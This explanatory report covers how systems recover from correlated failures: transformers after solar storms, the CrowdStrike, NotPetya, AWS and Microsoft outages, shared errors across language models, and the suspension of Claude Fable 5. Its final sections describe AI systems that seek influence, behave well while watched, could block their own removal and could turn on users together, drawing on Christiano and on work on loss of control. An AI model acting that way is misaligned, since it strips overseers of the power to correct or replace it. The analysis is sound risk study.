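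The American power industry also runs a national pool, the Spare Transformer Equipment Program. In 2010 its members had committed about 170 units, some of which were in use elsewhere. The pool left out transformers for the few lines that run at 765,000 volts. It also left out power-plant transformers, which made up a third of the capacity that Kappenman considered at risk from New England to Pennsylvania. The Department of Homeland Security and the industry's research institute also looked into small transportable transformers as a response to terrorist attacks. Such a unit has a capacity of about 300 megavolt-amperes (MVA) and might have to replace one of more than 1,000. That would be enough to keep a city's hospitals and water pumps going, but not its factories.

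How long replacement takes depends on three numbers. Let N be the transformers lost, S the spares that fit, and Y the number that factories can deliver each year on top of normal orders. If the first deliveries come after a wait of L years, the last damaged transformer gets its replacement after about

L + (N − S) / Y years

Suppose that 60 of the pooled spares fit and that factories can supply 60 extra units a year. Both figures are invented, and the second may be too high, since Kappenman estimated that the losses in his scenario would exceed a year's world output of that class. The table uses waits of one year, roughly the old lead time, and two and a half years, roughly the lead time in 2025. Dividing the number lost by the spares plus one year's extra output, N / (S + Y), gives a rough measure of the shortage. If the result is below one, the last replacement arrives within a year of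 the first factory deliveries.

| Transformers lost | Lost ÷ (spares + a year's output) | Last replacement, one-year wait | Last replacement, 2.5-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | weeks to months, from spares | weeks to months, from spares |
| 100 | 0.8 | 1.7 years | 3.2 years |
| 350 | 2.9 | 5.8 years | 7.3 years |

The spares are enough if tens of transformers are lost. At a hundred, the wait for new ones from the factories begins to matter, and at several hundred the recovery time depends almost entirely on how many the factories can make. If other countries had lost as many and took half of the extra output, replacing the 350 would take more than ten years.

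These times are for replacing the last transformer, and most people would get power back much earlier. The high-voltage network has some redundancy, and utilities would install the first replacement transformers where they restored power to the most customers and ration power elsewhere. Years of recovery may therefore mean years of a weak grid with rolling cuts and some districts still dark. Even these partial outages would slow every other repair, since transformer factories and their suppliers also need electricity.

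Preventing the damage would cost far less than repairing it. Lloyd's quoted an estimate of $100 million for devices that would block the storm currents at the 1,000 most vulnerable American transformers. Canada spent $1.2 billion protecting Québec's grid after 1989.

### Who could still help

In every published estimate, parts of the United States still have power. The 20 to 40 million people in the Lloyd's study were about 6 to 13 percent of the population at the time, slightly fewer than the 2017 hurricanes and fires affected, but they would be affected for much longer. The 130 million in Kappenman's 1921 scenario were more than 40 percent. In both cases, most of the endangered transformers are in the East, so much of the West and South could send spare transformers and generators, take in people who left, and supply power through whatever lines survived. Roodman also argued that undamaged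 regions could help if the damage were local, which he thought plausible if the magnetic extremes stayed in a few hot spots.

Canada and northern Europe are the places most likely to suffer along with the northern United States. Japan, where several large transformer makers are based, lies at a low magnetic latitude, as does most of Asia. The most important transformer factories would therefore probably keep working through all but the most unusual storms. The United States would have to compete for scarce foreign transformers, as it did for masks in spring 2020. Mask factories can increase output within weeks by adding a shift or converting another production line, but transformer makers would take far longer because they need skilled winders and special steel.

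Coordinating help might be harder than in 2020. The same storm can disrupt satellites, GPS and long-distance radio, and a long blackout would shut down mobile phone networks as their backup power ran out. States could then struggle to tell each other what they needed.

### The exercise of May 2024

The US government rehearsed its response to such a storm on 8 and 9 May 2024, two days before a real one reached its peak. NASA's *Space Weather Tabletop Exercise After-Action Report* describes an exercise in which more than 35 departments and agencies discussed what they would do as organisers read out new developments. Federal officials met at a laboratory in Maryland, while state, local and tribal officials met at FEMA's regional office in Denver.

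The scenario was set in January 2028. One solar eruption caused a severe storm, and the cloud from a second, stronger eruption arrived before the first storm ended. Forecast arrival times were off by many hours, and satellites gave about 30 minutes' notice that the second cloud carried a strong southward magnetic field. Denver then lost power, and a transformer that supplied its airport was found damaged.

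When the Pacific Northwest had power trouble during the first storm, the scenario had grid operators send it electricity from Denver's region, and the players discussed whether regional authorities had to approve this first. Then the second storm hit Denver. Its region now needed the power itself, and the group in Denver had to reconsider help it had been giving only hours earlier. A real region sending power would face the same risk, because forecasters can see a second cloud coming but learn which way its magnetic field points, and so how much harm it may do, only minutes before it arrives.

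The players agreed that the country has no detailed plan that sets out who has the final say on buying, ranking and allocating scarce resources in a solar storm. That gap would matter most if spares ran short. If a storm ruined a hundred transformers and there were only sixty spares, someone would have to choose which cities wait, and those cities would want to know who had authorized the choice. Few agencies had assessed their own weak points, although federal guidance from 2019 called for it. Officials without a scientific background struggled to understand how the warnings affected them, and by the third stage the volume of information was overwhelming people at both sites.

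The organisers deliberately left industry and foreign governments out of the exercise, so the players couldn't test the two relationships on which a long recovery would depend. Private companies own most of the American grid and would supply the spares, and much of the replacement equipment would come from overseas. A two-day discussion also doesn't show how people would behave after a week without power.

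In the days around the exercise and the real storm, FEMA and NOAA rewrote a daily briefing to describe likely effects instead of conditions on the Sun, and the State Department passed NOAA's warnings to more than 260 embassies and consulates. Improving a briefing is easier than buying transformers, but it was useful because an unclear warning would have delayed any request for help.

### If electricity and industry failed everywhere

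Some researchers have asked what would happen if the whole world lost its electricity and industry together, with no region left to send anything. Food would be a central concern because modern harvests depend on fertiliser, pesticides and diesel. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf and colleagues (2024) used a statistical model that relates today's yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat to such inputs to estimate yields without them.

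In the first year, when farmers could still ration existing stocks of fuel and chemicals, yields fell by 15 to 37 percent, depending on the crop. Once the stocks ran out, yields fell by 35 to 48 percent. Losses reached 75 percent in parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia, while most African countries lost less because their farms use fewer industrial inputs.

These estimates cover only losses in the field. Without lorries, refrigeration and working mills, much of the harvest would not reach people, so the effect on diets could be worse than the fall in yields. On the other hand, the model takes farms as they are now. People who knew that fertiliser was not coming would plant different crops, feed less grain to animals and put more labour into the fields. The estimates are best read as a measure of how much farming depends on industry.

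Moersdorf and colleagues mention solar storms as one of several possible causes of their scenario, along with nuclear explosions in the upper atmosphere, pandemics and cyber-attacks. The evidence on solar storms points to much less damage than that scenario assumes. Lloyd's estimates that up to an eighth of Americans could lose power for a long time. In the worst published case for the United States, 70 percent of electricity service collapses, but operators could restore much of it without new equipment. To create the conditions the crop model assumes, a storm would have to ruin transformers at nearly every latitude, including those that supply the transformer factories, and keep the power off until fuel and fertiliser stocks ran out. Storm currents weaken towards the equator, so the regions most likely to keep their grids include most of the countries whose farms would lose least.

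## Do software and AI systems fail everywhere at once, and who repairs them?

A solar storm weakens towards the equator, but faulty software can reach every country within hours. The worst software failures so far left most of the world's computers running, because each one hit only the users of a particular product or network. Engineers could therefore write a fix on working machines, and the affected organisations could install it. AI services have had smaller failures. In the best-known case, a government order made one company's newest model unavailable for about 18 days, but its users still had other models. There is no known case of AI systems from many companies failing together, although tests show that models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

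### One faulty file on 8.5 million machines

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a routine but faulty update for Falcon, its program for protecting company computers. Windows machines that received it crashed, restarted and crashed again. The update included malware signatures, the patterns Falcon uses to recognise malicious software, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices* (2024). *Four lessons Microsoft customers can learn from the CrowdStrike meltdown* (Foley, 2024) lists airlines, hospitals, banks, trains, broadcasters and shops among those affected.

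Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the crash affected about 8.5 million machines, less than one percent of all Windows computers. The disruption was much larger than that share suggests because many CrowdStrike customers run critical services. Otherwise unrelated hospitals and airlines ran Falcon and received the same file on the same day.

CrowdStrike replaced the file quickly, but a computer that crashes while starting up can't download the replacement. On many machines, somebody had to start Windows in a recovery mode and delete the bad file by hand. If this took 15 minutes per machine, repairing 8.5 million machines would take about 2.1 million hours, which is a year's work for a thousand people or 21 hours each for 100,000 technicians. The 15 minutes is an assumption for illustration, and some machines needed much longer.

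The work was spread across thousands of organisations, each repairing its own computers at the same time. Within days a significant number of machines were running again, although Foley expected the clean-up to take weeks or months to finish. Microsoft worked with CrowdStrike on a faster repair for machines in its own cloud, and with its competitors Amazon and Google on repairs for machines in theirs.

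### Maersk and the copy that a power cut saved

NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in June 2017, destroyed data on the computers it reached. Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018), which draws on Andy Greenberg's reporting for Wired, puts the worldwide damage at $10 billion. At the Danish shipping company Maersk, crews kept control of their ships, but customers couldn't book cargo and the gates at its port terminals stopped working, according to BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory*. Three days after the attack, several ports were still restoring their gates.

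Maersk's IT staff had backups of almost every individual server, three to seven days old. They couldn't find a backup of the domain controllers, the servers that hold the map of the company's network and control who may use what. Maersk had about 150 domain controllers. TimeMachineGo's *Sobering account of the NotPetya cyberattack* (2018) relates that each constantly copied its data to the others, so that any one could replace the rest. Maersk could have recovered from the loss of 149 controllers this way, but NotPetya wiped all those it could reach. The network was the coupling factor, because the connections that kept the copies up to date also exposed them to the malware.

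The malware could not reach one copy because a power cut had knocked a controller in Maersk's Ghana office offline before the attack, and it was still disconnected when the malware spread, according to Bekker (2018). The office's internet connection was so slow that sending several hundred gigabytes to Britain would have taken days. Nobody in the office had a British visa, so one employee flew to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague, who took it on the six-and-a-half-hour flight to London.

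The details are uncertain. Maersk's head of security, Andy Powell, later told a London conference that the surviving machine was in the company's Lagos office, according to Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*. BTW Media cautions that the Ghana account is not an official forensic report. In both versions, a power cut in West Africa saved the copy.

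After restoring its network map, Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 computers and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to its chair. Staff used manual workarounds in the meantime. Maersk put the cost at $250 million to $300 million. A correction like CrowdStrike's would not have helped, because the attack had destroyed information that only Maersk held. The company recovered because one copy of the map had survived by chance and flights were still running to transport it.

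### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies from data centres grouped into regions. On the night of 19 October 2025, its Northern Virginia region lost access to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. The cause was an error in the domain name system, which computers use to look up network addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the failure in unusual detail.

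One program writes plans that list the current addresses of DynamoDB's machines, and three copies of a second program put the plans into effect. That night, one copy ran very late and wrote an old plan over a newer one. Another copy, which had just finished installing the newest plan, then deleted the old plan while clearing out outdated ones. This left DynamoDB with no addresses, and people had to correct the blank entry because the automation couldn't. AWS runs three copies so that two remain if one fails, but this fault arose from two copies working at once.

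Engineers found the source of the trouble in 50 minutes and restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes. Most services were not back to normal for another 12 hours because work had piled up. A management system keeps track of the physical servers on which customers' virtual machines run, and it has to check in with each server every few minutes. These check-ins had lapsed during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew all of them at once, which took so long that many timed out and joined the queue again.

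AWS had no established procedure for this failure. Its engineers cut the flow of new requests and restarted some of the management machines, which cleared the queue. A backlog of network settings then delayed new virtual machines, and automatic health checks began removing healthy equipment from service because its settings hadn't arrived. The engineers eventually switched off the automatic removal. In the first hour and a half, they had also lacked some of their internal repair tools, which the outage had disabled.

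Virtual machines that were already running kept running normally. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use those copies. Most of the trouble stayed in one region, although some customers elsewhere couldn't sign in to the management console. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the affected services.

### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

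A larger outage began on 12 November 2026, when people across the world lost access to their Microsoft 365 email. According to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026), the service has about 430 million users, and the disruption affected users in more than 70 countries and lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes.

The fault came from a software fix that Microsoft had begun installing in July on the gateway servers through which users reach their email. The fix could freeze a server under heavy load, but it caused no trouble for more than three months. Microsoft's tests missed the defect because they used different traffic and older machines with fewer processor cores, and the defect was worse on newer machines. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), three conditions together exposed it: maintenance had reduced capacity, the Teams chat service had moved its traffic to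 the email gateways, and North American users were at their busiest.

Microsoft keeps two separate gateway systems with different designs so that services can switch between them when one has trouble, as ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains. Teams made such a switch about 15 hours before the outage. At the time, about 14 percent of the email gateway's capacity was out of service.

Once the first servers froze in Microsoft's Outlook outage, the system sent their users to the servers that still worked, and the extra load froze those too. In less than two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers had stopped responding. When four-fifths of a group are down, each remaining server would need to carry five times its usual load. A containment mechanism that should have kept the failure inside one group of servers also failed, so the traffic went to healthy servers worldwide and spread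 the fault's effects, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). Redistributing load is a form of mutual aid between machines, but unlike a state that can decline to lend its nurses, these servers had no effective limit on how much they took on.

Microsoft's engineers took three hours to conclude that the problem was missing servers and not a surge in traffic, and they first reversed the faulty change on part of the system 15 hours after the outage began. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), staff then had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the patch, restart it again and put it back. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* adds that waiting traffic overwhelmed some returning servers, which froze again.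 The usual tools for undoing an update were too slow because the faulty update was months old.

During the outage, some British health staff used paper records while hospitals cancelled some operations, and police forces asked people with urgent concerns to telephone. Air India temporarily rerouted its email, and its flights weren't affected. Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage. Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages, since the system had queued them and delivered them later.

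Some of the dependence was hard to foresee, since few people planning for an email outage would have thought of a hotel's chlorine alarms. Okunytė (2026) reports in *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* that the outage blocked warnings about chlorine at a German theme park hotel, and 15 guests were injured.

Cost estimates vary because they measure different things. The Anderson Economic Group put total losses at about $7 billion. Morningstar DBRS estimated insured losses at $300 million to $500 million, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026).

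| Failure | What the failed systems shared | What kept working | What limited the speed of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | One security product and its update | More than 99% of Windows machines | Work by hand at each machine |
| Maersk, 2017 | One company network | Ships, and one disconnected server | Finding a surviving copy, then reinstalling |
| AWS, 2025 | One address record in one region | Running virtual machines, most other regions | Backlogs after the fault itself was gone |
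| Microsoft, 2026 | One faulty fix on the gateway servers | Ordinary Windows computers, most Teams calls | Diagnosis, restarts in groups, returning traffic |

### A fix can be copied, but the work of installing it can't

Physical damage to a data centre resembles an ordinary disaster because intact regions can help, as undamaged states do after a hurricane. In March 2026, drone strikes damaged AWS buildings in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain and cut their power. Customers moved their work to Amazon data centres elsewhere (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*). A software fault can remove that help if every region runs the same faulty program, and most of the engineering effort that cloud companies put into separate regions is meant to prevent this.

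Software has one great advantage, however. Factories have to build every replacement transformer separately, but the second copy of a software correction costs almost nothing. The time to recover from a fault is roughly

d + m × h / w

where d is the time it takes to find the fault and write a correction, m is the number of damaged machines, h is the hours of work that each one needs, and w is the number of people doing the work. Only the second part grows with the number of machines. One team can write a single correction for the whole world, and if the machines can install it by themselves, h is close to zero.

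The number of organisations affected also matters less than it does after a hurricane. Intact regions have to divide their aid among the stricken ones, but after the CrowdStrike crash a bank's own technicians repaired its computers. If ten times as many banks are affected, there are also about ten times as many technicians, so m / w hardly changes. Small firms are worse off because they often share an outside contractor. If all of a contractor's clients lose their computers on the same morning, sharing the contractor saves them nothing, as with the ten regions whose needs always coincide.

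Few people have to touch equipment to restore centrally run services such as AWS and Microsoft 365. Recovery slows instead because customers' programs keep retrying, so the service returns to a larger load than it had when it failed. Engineers then have to readmit users gradually. A longer outage usually leaves a bigger backlog.

All of this assumes that the people who write the correction still have electricity, networks and working computers, some of which AWS's engineers briefly lacked. This kind of repair also fails if no copy of the lost data survives, as almost happened to Maersk.

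### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Using different AI models can protect companies from a shared fault only if the models fail on different occasions. Researchers who study this borrow the term "monoculture" from farming, where it means planting a single crop that one disease could destroy. Their early work on algorithmic monoculture dealt mainly with hiring.

In 2021, Kleinberg and Raghavan found that employers can end up worse off when many of them rank applicants with the same algorithm. In 2022, Creel and Hellman, and separately Bommasani and colleagues, warned that if every firm uses the same algorithm, an applicant it rates poorly may be rejected everywhere. Bommasani's group also suggested that models built from the same components would tend to fail the same people. Peng and Garg argued in 2024 that a shared algorithm could help applicants on average, since those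 who get offers tend to get several and can choose.

Most of this work was theoretical or used simpler programs than today's large language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested large language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They took the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. They then counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

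When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Each question has three wrong answers, so models choosing at random would have agreed a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, the models agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Nearly every pair agreed more often than chance would predict, including every pair on the Hugging Face board. The most surprising pair was a Google model and one from the company Writer, which chose the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has announced any link between them.

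Kim and colleagues then looked at which pairs of models agreed more in their errors. Having the same maker added about 7 percentage points of agreement on the Hugging Face board and 2 on Helm. Sharing an underlying architecture added about 8 on the Hugging Face board, the only one where they could compare it. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even across different companies, and on Helm accuracy mattered more than having the same maker. If the pattern holds, improving the models makes each one fail less often but leaves the remaining failures more alike.

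In a third test, 20 models from five companies rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. When one company's model scored an applicant higher or lower than a human did, another company's model tended to err in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65. Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the quarter of applicants they ranked highest. Random ranking would have left only 0.3 percent of applicants without an interview at any firm. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. Some of that gap is probably legitimate, because sensible employers would agree that certain applicants don't suit a job.

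Exam questions can also exaggerate how often AI models fail together. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) covers 37 models and more than 12,000 questions. All 37 models failed the same 160 questions. Every model chose the same wrong answer on one of these, and 36 did so on six more. The paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test, so the models may sometimes have been right and the answer key wrong.

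Newer results agree with Kim's. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) benchmarks 15 models. On average, 87 percent of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 was correct on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. All 15 were wrong on 1.6 percent of the questions. If each model had been wrong half the time and their errors had been independent, all 15 would have failed together on only 0.003 percent.

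This matters most where one model checks another. Suppose a clinic asks two models the same question with four possible answers and trusts any answer they agree on. Suppose also that each model is wrong 5 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would choose the same wrong answer in about 8 cases out of 10,000. If the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and then chooses the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, as on Helm, both choose the same wrong answer in 150 cases out of 10,000. The 5 percent and the half are invented for this example. The second model still catches 70 percent of the first one's errors, but the clinic may believe it catches nearly all of them.

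None of these tests involved a model that suddenly stopped working or became much worse. They measure models' routine errors. A sudden common failure would need a shared cause, such as a faulty component, a poisoned data source, or an attack that works on many models. The results make it plausible that such a cause could affect several companies' models together, but the tests didn't measure how often this would happen.

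### Fewer suppliers than products

Many of the more than 2,000 models on the leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used are versions of a few base models. An organisation that buys software from ten vendors may find that several of them rely on the same underlying model.

A bank could also come to depend on Claude through a contractor, without signing a contract with Anthropic. Anthropic has announced on its website that the consultancy TCS will give 50,000 employees in 56 countries access to Anthropic's Claude models and build products on them for banks, hospitals and government bodies. DXC, another contractor, plans to integrate Claude into systems that banks and airlines use.

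AI companies also depend on the same software and cloud firms as everyone else. During the Microsoft outage, the tools that let OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems read users' Microsoft email and calendars returned errors. This is a small example of how one fault can affect competing AI companies with unrelated models. AWS, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare had 18 major cloud outages between January and 10 November 2026, out of 62 since January 2020, according to a tracker that the Financial Express cites. The tracker counts incidents, not how many customers each one affected.

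Concentration also affects whether the remaining suppliers can take over. Suppose n providers of equal size each use a share u of their computing capacity, and one stops. If its users spread evenly over the others, each of those will need u × n / (n − 1) of its capacity. With three providers at 70 percent, the remaining two would each need 105 percent, so they would have to slow down or turn people away. With ten, the remaining nine would each need only 78 percent. These numbers are invented, and real providers can also cut off free users or switch to smaller models that need less computing. The same kind of overload brought down Microsoft's gateway servers.

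### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities and safeguards against their misuse. A few days later, on 12 June, it received a US government export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

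The company had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, who lost access to it the same day. Vercel, whose gateway gives software developers access to many companies' models, also suspended it for all users, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. Vercel told them it didn't know whether access would return.

Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a technique for getting around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the technique had exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, so the department and its partners could no longer use its products. The June order was the first government action to suspend general access to a model, according to *Fable's return and fallout*.

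Access returned worldwide on 1 July, Schenck (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*. It had been unavailable for about 18 days, or 19 by the count in IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. Anthropic had added a filter to the restored service that blocks sensitive requests before they reach the model, and warned that it might also block some legitimate coding work. BridgeMind, a benchmark group, complained that the system now often passed tasks to the older Opus 4.8. Fable 5's score on the group's debugging benchmark fell from 86.2 to 25.9, though nobody has independently verified those scores.

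The suspension of Fable 5 probably did little lasting harm. Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, stayed available throughout, so users had alternatives. Fable 5 had also been public for only a few days, so few businesses can have built much around it. Withdrawing a model that companies had relied on for two years would be a much better test of how dependent they are.

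Every repair described so far needed engineers, but there was nothing to repair in Fable 5 when the order came. Its return depended on talks between a company and a government, which no outside crew could have sped up. A legal rule can also be a common-mode cause that could remove several companies' models together, since it can take effect on every company it covers on the same day. Anthropic argued that the same standard, applied across the industry, would in effect stop every leading company from releasing new models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the order look unreasonable, and older models would presumably have stayed in use.

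Ordinary technical faults have also interrupted AI services. Haranas's list of the ten biggest cloud outages of 2026 includes a series of Claude outages in August and an outage of Google's Gemini. Each entry concerns a single company.

### Stopped, wrong or hostile

In a correlated AI failure, the systems could stop, give wrong output everywhere, or act against the people who use them. These failures need very different repairs.

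| | The service stops | The output is wrong | The systems act against their users |
|---|---|---|---|
| When users notice | At once | Perhaps weeks later | Depends on whether the systems conceal it |
| Known cases at scale | Yes, one provider at a time | Shared errors in tests, but no known sudden failure across providers | None |
| Closest software failure | AWS, Microsoft | CrowdStrike's faulty file | NotPetya |
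| Main work of repair | Restarting, or moving to another provider | Finding and redoing past work | Rebuilding from copies the systems couldn't reach |

A stopped service is the easiest failure to deal with because everybody knows about it. People can switch to another model, or do the task themselves if they still know how. Apart from the backlog, the damage also stops growing when the service returns. Nobody has experienced several large providers stopping in the same week. The only evidence on that comes from software and cloud outages, which have hit one company at a time.

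Wrong output does more harm the longer it goes unnoticed. Suppose a model handles 10,000 insurance claims a day and a bad update makes it misjudge some of them for 30 days. The provider can restore the previous version in an hour, but 300,000 claims still need checking, and at ten minutes each that is 50,000 hours of work. The clinic calculation suggests that a second company's model, used to check the first, would have missed many of the errors, so the insurer would need people who can judge claims themselves.

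Many backup systems also cope better with a component that stops responding than with one that returns bad data. During the AWS outage, customers couldn't open support requests for nearly three hours, although the support centre had moved to another region as planned. The centre depended on a subsystem that holds account details. AWS had designed the centre to keep working if that subsystem failed to respond, but the subsystem returned invalid data instead, and the centre locked out legitimate customers.

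Hostile action by AI systems across many organisations has never happened. Known cases of individual AI agents exceeding their instructions show that this can happen in one place, but not how often it would happen in many places at once. The closest software precedent is NotPetya, but that malware followed a fixed program and didn't respond to Maersk's repairs, whereas an AI system trying to keep control could interfere with the people removing it. Many engineers now use AI to write and check code, so they would also have to decide which tools they could still trust before starting repairs.

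## Would a correlated AI failure leave anyone able to help?

If AI systems in many sectors and places had failed together in 2026, plenty of people could probably have helped, because most organisations that use AI still have staff who remember how to work without it. Some AI researchers worry about a later time, when people have handed far more work to AI and nobody outside the failure knows how to put things right. The evidence for some steps in their argument is much better than for others.

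### The argument

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano imagined AI systems gradually taking over the work of companies, police forces and governments. Developers train these systems by keeping whatever performs well. A system that seeks influence for its own purposes would also perform well, because people give more responsibility to systems that do good work. Training might therefore fail to remove it, and it could do useful work for years.

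Christiano, who researches AI alignment, wrote in an essay that at some point society "could not recover from a correlated automation failure". Systems that seek influence would then have little reason to keep behaving well, since nobody could remove them after a breakdown. He expected the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would react badly to the shock, making conditions stranger for the others until they failed too, while frightened people made mistakes. But in the discussion below the essay, he said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

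In a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave a further reason why people couldn't easily go back. If they had delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, he said, they would have no other way to get it done, and the AI employees could stop anyone who tried to replace them.

People could also gradually lose the ability to help, without any breakdown. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people's labour. As AI replaces that labour, companies that keep humans closely in charge lose business to companies that don't, and people slowly lose control of institutions. Firms and students also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment.

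*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "state of vulnerability" for a world in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. People might create this state by giving systems more access under competitive pressure, or the systems might create it by getting around their limits. The trigger could be misalignment, meaning that a system pursues goals its makers didn't intend, or an ordinary malfunction.

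Together, these works suggest an argument that none of them states in full:

1. Essential work in many sectors needs AI.
2. The AI systems fail together.
3. People can't do the work themselves, because they have lost the skills.
4. Engineers can't restore the AI, because they need AI to do so.
5. No region keeps enough independent capacity to help the others.

If all five claims hold, recovery is slow or impossible, and a hostile AI system needs less power to prevail. If each claim had an even chance of being true and they were independent, all five would hold only about 3 percent of the time. But they are related, because growing reliance on AI makes most of them more likely.

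### How much essential work needs AI?

Few companies seem to depend heavily on AI agents, the systems that act on their own. In a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI, just under a quarter said they used agents at least moderately (Jackson, 2026, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*). Use is also a poor measure of dependence, since a company may use agents every day and still have staff who could do the same work more slowly.

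Dependence on AI may rise in sectors where a failure would matter a lot. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes a food system that relies on AI for irrigation, pest control and logistics, where an initial failure could spread quickly. It also warns that whole sectors may come to rely on the same few models.

A little arithmetic shows how use and skill combine. Let u be the share of an economy's work that runs on AI, and m the share of that work that people could take over by hand. If all the AI stops, the share of the economy that keeps running is

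1 − u(1 − m)

The table shows results for this case from the rebuilding model with linked industries, using the same invented parameters as before and no outside help. The model assumes that the AI never comes back and that people have to rebuild without it.

| Work that runs on AI | Share of it that people can take over | Economy still running | Weeks to reach 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 13 |
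| 50% | 10% | 55% | 27 |
| 90% | 50% | 55% | 27 |
| 90% | 10% | 19% | 78 |

An economy that does nine-tenths of its work with AI but keeps half of its skills recovers as well as one that does half of its work with AI and keeps a tenth of its skills. The worst delays occur only when heavy AI use is combined with lost skills, so estimating the delay requires measuring the skills that remain as well as how many companies use AI.

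### Would the systems fail together?

So far, outages of AI services have affected one provider at a time, although models from different companies often make the same mistakes in tests. In Christiano's scenario, systems from different companies could all stop cooperating at once, even without a shared fault or any communication, because each recognises the same opportunity.

This requires many systems to have such goals and to reach the same judgment about when to act. Christiano wrote that he didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Training changes a system in small steps, which might give developers well-behaved systems before influence-seeking becomes sophisticated enough to work. He still thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

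Ordinary malfunctions can also affect more than one model. Stix and colleagues give the example of an odd string of letters that almost never appeared in the training data for OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. When users asked what it meant, they got an explanation of the word "distribute" instead. The error was harmless, but nobody had predicted it, and it occurred in two generations of models.

Stix and colleagues conclude that a world in a state of vulnerability would almost certainly face a loss of control eventually, since nobody can rule out every malfunction in advance. This conclusion depends on the yearly chance of a trigger not falling quickly towards zero. They give no probabilities, but if it stayed at 1 percent, the chance of at least one trigger would be 39 percent over fifty years and 63 percent over a century. If it started at 1 percent and halved every year as engineers learned,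 the chance of a trigger ever occurring would be only about 2 percent. Stix and colleagues argue that the yearly chance won't fall quickly towards zero, because each change in what a system can do or is allowed to do alters the risk again. But they accept that good testing, monitoring and emergency plans might hold off the failure indefinitely.

### Have people lost the skills?

The best evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. Hospitals measure doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

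In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI software. The 19 doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review that reports these figures, found no other direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after using it. All of the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, the researchers told The Hospitalist, so inexperience can't explain the result.

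The study wasn't randomised, so changes in the patients or the season might account for some of the fall. Workload might too, since the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested the workload explanation in comments to the UK's Science Media Centre, republished by Science Media Centre Spain (2025). Detection also fell more at centres that had started with higher rates. This surprised the researchers, but a rate that was high partly by luck would tend to fall anyway.

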